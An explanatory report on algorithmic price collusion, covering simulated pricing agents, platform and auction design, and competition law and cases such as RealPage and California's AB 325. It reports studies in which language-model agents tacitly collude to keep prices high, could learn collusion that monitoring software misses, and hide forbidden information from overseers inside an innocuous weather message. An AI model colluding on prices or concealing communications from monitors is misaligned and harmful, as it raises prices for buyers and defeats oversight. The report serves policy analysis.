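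Compliance has been poor too. insider.gr's *Γερμανία* reports that the consumer service Mehr Tanken found 2,995 of 15,240 stations had raised prices outside the permitted time. The count excludes increases made within half an hour of noon. Station operators blame outdated technology and slow reporting of price changes.

In December 2026 the German cabinet adopted a temporary fuel price cap based on purchase costs plus a set margin, according to dpa-AFX's *Regeln beim Spritpreisdeckel werden verschärft* (2026). Parliament still had to approve it. A cap limits high prices whatever their cause, but it can also give sellers an obvious price to settle on. In one of Bichler and colleagues' simulated markets, language-model agents did this and charged close to the highest allowed price.

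### Should firms act at the same time?

Batch auctions and daily pricing make firms act at the same moment, but in simulations, programs collude more easily when they act simultaneously. Conjeaud and colleagues therefore treat their results as an argument against FuelWatch.

The argument is weaker for petrol than it looks. Petrol stations can see each other's current prices, and simulated programs with that information colluded whatever their timing. Each program also learned over a million updates, which would take more than 2,700 years at one a day. In Germany, only price rises have to happen at the same time. Daily pricing is a greater risk with software that is already trained or learns quickly, such as language-model agents.

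The simulations fit batch auctions better. With ten auctions a second, a program could complete a million rounds in 28 hours of trading. Keeping orders secret until the auction wouldn't prevent coordination, since spontaneous coupling needs no information about rivals, and Dou and colleagues' trading programs needed only the last price to retaliate.

But in continuous trading, dealers' programs already respond to each other within microseconds, so they move almost simultaneously. The simulations also had only two sellers of slightly different goods, whereas many dealers may compete to trade the same share. And the simulations leave out the losses on outdated offers that batching is meant to prevent. If batching cut trading costs by 17 per cent, collusion would have to raise the remaining costs by about a fifth before customers were worse off.

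FuelWatch is a poor guide to batch auctions because Perth's fuel retailers could see who had raised prices and who had followed, and each price stood for a whole day. An exchange can hide who placed each order. Anyone testing a batch auction should therefore use dealer algorithms that learn, and vary the information they receive after each round.

Online marketplaces can instead spread price changes out. They often process sellers' updates themselves, so they could add random delays, as Conjeaud and colleagues suggest. Giving every seller the same delay would remove the speed advantage that Brown and MacKay's form of coercion relies on, though a marketplace that earns money from fast updates may not want to do this. With separate random delays, a shop might have to wait to correct a mistake or respond to a shortage.

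### Current prices or averages

A seller that sees only its rival's average price may miss a short price cut. Suppose the rival usually charges 1.78 but charges 1.61 for a tenth of the time between two updates. Its average is then 1.763, and a program that rounds prices to steps of about 0.04 may not register any change. If the program misses the cut, it won't punish it, so undercutting becomes more attractive.

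Conjeaud and colleagues recommend that marketplaces give sellers statistics collected over time rather than competitors' current prices. Showing averages may not prevent collusion if the marketplace applies all price changes at once, such as at midnight, because programs that changed prices simultaneously colluded even with averages. Hiding the rival's price also lowered prices in Bichler and colleagues' tests of language-model agents.

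A marketplace can show buyers the current prices they need to compare offers while limiting the scraping, or automated copying, of whole catalogues. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest regulating scraping for this reason. Another option is to publish only some prices. Austria lists only the cheaper half of fuel stations, which gives each station a reason to lower its price so that drivers can find it. Competitors also have more difficulty following an expensive station's prices through the official list.

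These limits would be hard to enforce. A seller can pose as a shopper, pay people to collect prices or buy the data elsewhere, and large firms can more easily afford to do so. Unequal access could be worse than no limit, as suggested by the rise in Melbourne's petrol margins after Coles left the price-sharing platform. There is also reason to doubt that cutting transparency altogether would help. Research that Conjeaud and colleagues cite finds that Germany's fuel-price database increased competition, even though stations could see the prices too.

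### Sending buyers to the cheaper seller

A marketplace can make price cuts more rewarding without changing what information sellers have. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give sellers who cut prices more exposure to buyers. The shoe market shows why a simple rule may not be enough.

Suppose the marketplace shows each shopper only the cheaper brand, choosing one at random if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge 1.80, each earns 0.276 a round on average, and a seller that slightly undercuts the other doubles its earnings for that round. If the sellers competed for only one round, the price would fall to the unit cost of 1. Buyers would then gain 1.00 per shopper, compared with 0.715 when the marketplace shows both brands and the sellers compete.

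Sellers can still collude if they care enough about future profits. The threat of a permanent price war deters undercutting if δ is at least 0.5, and most of the simulated programs use 0.95. If both sellers keep charging 1.80, buyers pay a little less than they would under a monopoly that offered both brands, but they lose the choice between brands, so they gain only 0.29 instead of 0.327.

A stronger rule lets the seller that cut its price keep the favoured position in later rounds, as long as it doesn't raise the price again. With a δ of 0.95, undercutting at 1.80 would be worthwhile if the seller kept the position for 14 rounds, even if it earned nothing afterwards. The rival's threat of a price war is no longer an effective deterrent because the rival cannot immediately win the buyers back.

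Johnson and colleagues found something similar in simulations with Q-learning programs. Under simpler steering rules, the programs could take turns winning buyers and share the profit. Rules that used past prices and treated sellers unequally disrupted this and lowered prices. Such rules need little information about costs or demand, but they reduce choice and can hide a better product. They also depend on the marketplace's operator wanting low prices, and Affonso's simulated platform learned to sell its top positions instead.

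### Dealers who adapt to the rule

Trading venues can also steer customers' orders, but dealers sometimes need wide spreads to cover real risks. In *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a rule meant to act mainly when the market is calm and a wide spread is harder to justify.

In the simulation, ten learning dealers each set their quotes one to seven ticks from a reference price, a distance called the half-spread. The venue estimates how risky the market is from recent public prices. It announces how strongly it will favour tight quotes before the dealers quote, then sends dealers with tighter quotes a larger share of a fixed number of orders. A dealer that undercuts nine rivals by three ticks during an intervention gets about half the orders instead of a tenth. The venue intervenes in only about one decision in five to avoid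 putting constant pressure on dealers.

The researchers let the dealers relearn under each version of the rule before comparing results. In calm periods, well-timed interventions reduced customers' costs in all 20 groups of dealers, by an average of 0.040 ticks compared with the same interventions at random times. Costs in calm periods rose when dealers saw an outdated announcement or when the venue gave the extra orders to a dealer that had not earned them.

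The gain came with higher trading costs for customers in volatile periods. The better timing is worthwhile only for a venue that weights costs in calm periods more than 1.38 times as heavily as costs in volatile ones. Ordinary competition is also unusually weak in the main test, because a tighter quote attracts no extra orders unless the venue intervenes. An exchange where customers already look for the best quote might gain less.

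### Telling agents to compete, or making collusion expensive

A regulator could also try to change the instructions given to language-model agents. Garra tested a prompt warning, expected damages and an additional seller in the DeepSeek version of the shoe market. The warning reduced pricing above the competitive level but did not eliminate it.

Under the second intervention, agents lost part of their profit according to the damages they could expect to pay. Garra based it on a model by Harrington in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge do. In the shoe market, a seller charging the monopoly price overcharges by 0.452 on 0.365 sales per shopper, or 0.165 per shopper, and earns 0.115 more than under competition. With triple damages, the monopoly price no longer earns more than competing if the chance of detection is at least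 23 per cent. Deterring every shared price above the competitive level takes a chance of about 30 per cent, because smaller overcharges are harder to deter.

In Garra's experiment, expected damages brought prices under the profit wording close to the competitive level and removed the significant gap between the two wordings. But a real regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, which is the hardest part of proving an overcharge. The additional seller had the strongest effect, pushing prices under both wordings below the competitive level for a market with such an entrant. Somebody would have to pay for that seller, and honest firms would lose profit too. These agents were also not very collusive before the interventions, so there was less collusion to reduce than there would have been with GPT-4.

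*Institutional AI* compares a written ban with enforced rules in a market where pairs of agents choose how much of several goods to sell. In the enforced version, published rules specify which conduct is permitted, the penalties for violations and how a firm can return to good standing. Software checks public market results for signs of coordination, applies the penalties and keeps a permanent log. It never changes an agent's decision directly.

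The researchers ran 90 games under each set of rules, using six combinations of models. Severe collusion occurred in half the games without rules and in 5.6 per cent of those with enforcement. The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement. Both experiments therefore suggest that consequences work better than instructions, although Garra's warning had some effect. However, enforcement depends on how well the software can identify collusion. Two firms may specialise in different goods without colluding, because each is better at making its own, and agents could learn to collude in ways the software doesn't check for.

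A regulator might instead require simpler software, with less memory or fewer inputs. Dou and colleagues warn that this could reduce one form of collusion and worsen another. Punishment ended when their trading programs could no longer see the last price. But over-pruning, the excessive caution that programs learn from chance losses, doesn't depend on remembering that price, and a cruder learning method would make it more common. Rules for noisy markets would have to improve how programs learn, for instance by making them average over more rounds before giving up on an order size.

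## What competition law reaches

Suppose an authority tests copies of two shoe sellers' programs and finds that they respond to a price cut with a price war. That is good evidence of tacit collusion, but in most countries the authority could not fine the sellers for it, because cartel laws prohibit agreements between competitors, not high prices.

### Why an agreement matters

The main US law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires proof of an agreement. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal even if the price never rises above the competitive level, so proving a violation doesn't require estimating costs or demand. Competitors don't break the law merely by watching each other and raising prices in step, which US courts call conscious parallelism. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains that parallel conduct supports a case only alongside an agreement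 or "plus factors", which are further signs that the firms did not decide independently.

EU law goes somewhat further, because Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. UK law likewise covers both agreements and concerted practices. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 1975, in a case about sugar producers, that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, as long as they don't influence each other through direct or indirect contact.

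In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi gives two reasons why the law tolerates tacit collusion. The first is that it is hard to prove, because firms also charge similar prices when they respond independently to the same costs and demand. The second is that it is hard to remedy. A court can order two shoe sellers to stop talking to each other, but if they have never talked, the court would have to set their prices itself or stop them from publishing prices, which buyers need to compare offers.

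The rule that permits tacit collusion did limited harm while people set prices, because three or more human sellers who cannot communicate rarely keep prices high. If software is better at tacit collusion, the same rule will permit more of it.

### Posters on Amazon

Competition law most easily reaches human cartels that use software to carry out their agreements. Trod and GB eye, which sold posters and frames on Amazon's UK marketplace, agreed not to undercut each other and set their repricing software accordingly. The CMA ruled against them in August 2016. According to Mondaq, it fined Trod 163,371 pounds and gave GB eye immunity for reporting the cartel. The agreement was enough to prove the case, regardless of how the software worked.

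Software can also spread the effects of an illegal agreement to firms that took no part in it. In 2018 the European Commission fined four electronics manufacturers 111 million euros for restricting the prices that online retailers could charge. Many large retailers used programs that matched competitors' prices, so when a manufacturer kept the price high at one retailer, it also affected prices at others.

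### One supplier, many clients

Firms that share a supplier may never contact each other. Eturas ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. The company messaged the agencies about capping online discounts at 3 per cent, then changed the software to enforce the cap.

In January 2016 the Court of Justice held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice, unless it publicly distanced itself or reported the matter to the authorities. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. Under this ruling, a shop that knows its supplier is holding down every client's discounts faces much greater legal risk than one that buys a program with the same effect but has no reason to suspect it.

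US courts have been less willing to find an agreement between a supplier's clients. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued Las Vegas hotels that got price recommendations from the same software. The hotels were free to reject those recommendations, and the guests did not argue on appeal that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another. A federal appeals court ruled for the hotels in August 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2026. Sethi reads the appeals court's decision as treating shared use of such a service as conscious parallelism.

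In the rent cases, the US Department of Justice accused RealPage of pooling landlords' private data, which the hotel case did not involve. But the main federal cases against the company ended in settlements, so no court has decided whether its software broke the law.

### What RealPage agreed to

The Department of Justice and RealPage filed their settlement on 24 November 2025. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) contains no admission by RealPage and no ruling on the facts. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

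RealPage's software may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data to set rents. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists further conditions:

- RealPage may train its models on private lease data only if the data is at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
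- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices.
- It must stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and stop discussing pricing strategies or trends based on private data at meetings about the software.
- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

These terms restrict the flow of information but still let competing landlords use the same program. They may not prevent high prices from arising in the way Cao and Hu describe, since a shared model could still learn from year-old results that recommending high prices is profitable. The ban on local estimates should make it harder for the software to learn how much renters in a particular city will pay.

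Renters brought a separate class action against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. A Tennessee court approved settlements in October 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The class includes renters nationwide whose flats were covered by the software between October 2018 and November 2025. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the overcharge at 25 dollars per flat per month. At that rate, the fund of nearly 360 million dollars would repay the full overcharge for the whole period on only about 170,000 flats, before legal fees.

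North Carolina's own case was still active when the judge approved the federal settlement with RealPage, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. In July 2026 the Department of Justice filed papers on a proposed settlement with another landlord, Willow Bridge.

### Programs that learn on their own

There seems to be no decided case about separate programs that learned to keep prices high without human help. Suppose two shoe sellers each choose their own Q-learning program, which reads only public prices, and the programs learn to punish price cuts. The sellers have made no promises and had no contact. The programs' reactions look like the intelligent adaptation that the Court of Justice allows, and like what US law calls conscious parallelism. High prices that result from learning errors are even harder to call an agreement.

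The FTC's case over Amazon's Project Nessie tests another route, the FTC's own statute against unfair methods of competition. According to Sethi, the judge who let the claim proceed treated the tool as unilateral conduct by Amazon, which the statute covers only if the FTC also shows anticompetitive intent. That intent would be hard to show for a shop that did not know what its program had learned.

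In a market investigation, the UK's CMA can remedy problems caused by coordination without having to show that firms agreed or intended to coordinate. This power is therefore one of the few that clearly extend to independent learners. The CMA cannot use such an investigation to fine firms for past prices, but it can order changes to how a market works.

The answer could change if the programs can message each other. Authorities hold firms responsible for their automated systems, so a written price agreement between two language-model agents would probably count as the contact that EU law requires, even if neither owner had asked for it. Such an agreement might be hard to find. The CMA cites an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

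### New laws in California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 325 (AB 325) has applied to all industries since 1 January 2026. It prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" either as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade or while coercing someone else to adopt the price it recommends. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* describes such an algorithm as any method used by two or more people that draws on competitor data to recommend or influence a price.

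The coercion rule does not require a conspiracy, but the law never defines coercion. The rule is unlikely to cover the kind of coercion that Brown and MacKay describe, because nobody makes the slow seller follow an algorithm's recommendation.

Under AB 325, plaintiffs also need only show that a conspiracy is plausible when they file a case, without ruling out independent action. Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Mondaq's account describes it as a dramatic lowering of the standard, while *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* (Brumfield, 2026) notes that most California courts already applied a similar one. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies from $1 million to $6 million per violation.

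In June 2026, drivers brought a proposed class action under California antitrust law against Marathon, BP, 7-Eleven and other fuel retailers. They allege that the retailers handed confidential data and pricing decisions to a software company, Kalibrate, according to Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*. Like the rent cases, this one concerns competitors that share a software supplier.

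New York's law, in effect since 15 December 2025, covers only housing but is much broader within that market. *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (New York State Senate, 2025) applies to software that performs a "coordinating function". Such software collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two separate owners or managers, processes them, and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows its recommendations is treated as having made an unlawful agreement, even without proof that landlords agreed on anything.

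Read literally, the definition could cover a landlord whose own program learns from two competitors' advertised rents, because it doesn't require competitors to use the same software or the data to be confidential. A court might still read "collecting" data "from" owners more narrowly.

That breadth made the law vulnerable in court. RealPage sued, arguing that the ban violated its First Amendment right to free speech. On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily barred New York's attorney general from enforcing the ban against landlords. She treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which a state may restrict only if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026), she objected that the ban did not distinguish between public and private data.

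The decision is not final, and Judge Caproni called it a "close call" (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test*, 2026). A separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete, including by supplying such software, remains in force. The order does not bind private plaintiffs. On 14 October, the attorney general asked the judge to reconsider. RealPage opposed the request later that month (Monterose, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 2026).

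New Jersey's narrower rule on rent-setting software takes effect on 1 July 2027 and focuses on competitors' nonpublic information and parallel pricing. Connecticut also restricts this software but allows the use of public data.

| Rule | What must be proved | Separate programs that learn from public prices |
|---|---|---|
| US Sherman Act, Section 1 | An agreement | Probably not covered |
| EU treaty, Article 101 | An agreement or concerted practice | Probably not covered |
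| AB 325, conspiracy rule | Use or supply of a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy | Not covered without a conspiracy |
| AB 325, coercion rule | Use or supply of a common pricing algorithm, and coercion to adopt its price | Not covered without coercion |
| New York, rule for landlords (enforcement by the state blocked) | Knowing or reckless use of recommendations from coordinating software | Possibly covered, for housing only |
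| New York, rule for suppliers and others | Knowingly or recklessly helping landlords agree not to compete | Probably not covered |

### Where the authorities stand

Authorities broadly agree that competitors may not exchange confidential data through a supplier. In its March 2026 guidance, the CMA tells firms not to let such data influence their prices, even if they never see it, and warns pricing consultants that they can be liable too. The CMA now offers leniency to firms that report such exchanges, and up to £250,000 to people who report a cartel. It also says in the guidance that using algorithms or AI to set prices is not inherently a problem.

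The US Department of Justice has pursued the same concern in its rent cases. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the settlement as ending the use of competitively sensitive information and practices that aligned competing landlords' prices. These cases do not show how the department would treat programs that each learn on their own from public prices.

The European Commission says it is investigating algorithmic pricing but has revealed little about its targets. In July 2025 a senior official confirmed that several cartel investigations involved algorithmic pricing. According to Mondaq, another said in March 2026 that the Commission was pursuing cases and reviewing pricing algorithms on a large scale for warning signs. Neither statement explains how the Commission would prove a concerted practice between algorithms that learn independently.

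France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, considered AI agents in its Opinion 26-A-05 of 17 July 2026. Its summary, *AI agents*, reports that firms and other organisations raised the risk of algorithmic collusion, particularly if agents begin to negotiate prices. Agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France. The authority recommends fully applying existing rules and trying non-binding measures before any new regulation, which should be at EU level.

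Most of the opinion concerns other risks, such as who controls which products an agent recommends. But it also finds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84 per cent of the market for AI agents. If sellers choose their pricing agents from the same few companies, many competitors will use the same model without having agreed to.

### Should the law go further?

Fast pricing also benefits buyers. A shop can cut its price as soon as its costs fall or unsold stock builds up, and a pricing program can match a rival's discount within a minute. The CMA says automation can also lower firms' costs and make it easier for new competitors to enter the market. A rule that stopped programs from responding to competitors' prices would prevent them from matching discounts as well as from retaliating.

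If firms were liable for outcomes, courts would not have to find an agreement. But a court would have to estimate the competitive price, and a small error could lead it to punish honest firms. Suppose that in the shoe market the court estimated μ, which measures how different buyers think the brands are, at 0.20 when it was really 0.25. It would calculate a competitive price of about 1.39 and find that two sellers competing at 1.473 were overcharging by 0.08. Sellers would also find such a law hard to obey, since the competitive price depends on their rivals' costs as well as their own.

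Sethi instead proposes punishing avoidable design choices by treating the use of a collusive algorithm as a tacit agreement under existing US law. Courts would inspect code for fixed rules that coordinate prices, and simulate learning programs to see whether they settle on reward-punishment schemes. For shared software, they would test whether the average price its users charge rises with the number of users. Sethi argues that this would not deter efficient pricing, because firms could switch to a harmless algorithm.

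The argument is convincing for fixed rules, which an owner can read and change, but weaker for learning programs. In a simulation, a general tendency to return to familiar prices can look like punishment, while programs that keep prices high through shared errors would show no punishment. The test for shared software would similarly miss a supplier that, as in Harrington's model, only makes prices swing more with demand. It could also produce false alarms if landlords adopted the software fastest in cities where rents were already rising.

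A duty to test pricing software and keep records would be easier to comply with. Time-stamped prices, program versions and the instructions given to language models would let an authority reconstruct how sellers reacted to each other. Today the CMA only advises firms to audit their data and methods where needed. Putting most of the duty on software suppliers would spare small shops the work. Unless testing is required, laws that punish knowing or reckless conduct can give firms a reason not to test, because a firm that found retaliation in its own tests could no longer claim ignorance.

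Certification before use would stop some harmful programs from reaching the market, and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* supports it for reasoning agents. But a program's behavior depends on its rivals, what it learns later and, for a language model, the wording of its instructions, so certifying the model alone would give little assurance about its behavior in use. The expense could also drive out small suppliers and leave more competitors sharing the same software. Certification makes most sense for a program that many competitors will run with the same settings.

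Keeping the current rules would avoid these drawbacks and is a reasonable choice where the evidence comes mainly from simulations. Existing law already covers human cartels and much of the exchange of confidential data. But with algorithms that learn independently, authorities could wait indefinitely for an agreement to turn up. A power like the UK's market investigation suits this problem better than a new offence, because it lets an authority order changes to future pricing without having to blame a seller that did not know what its program had learned.
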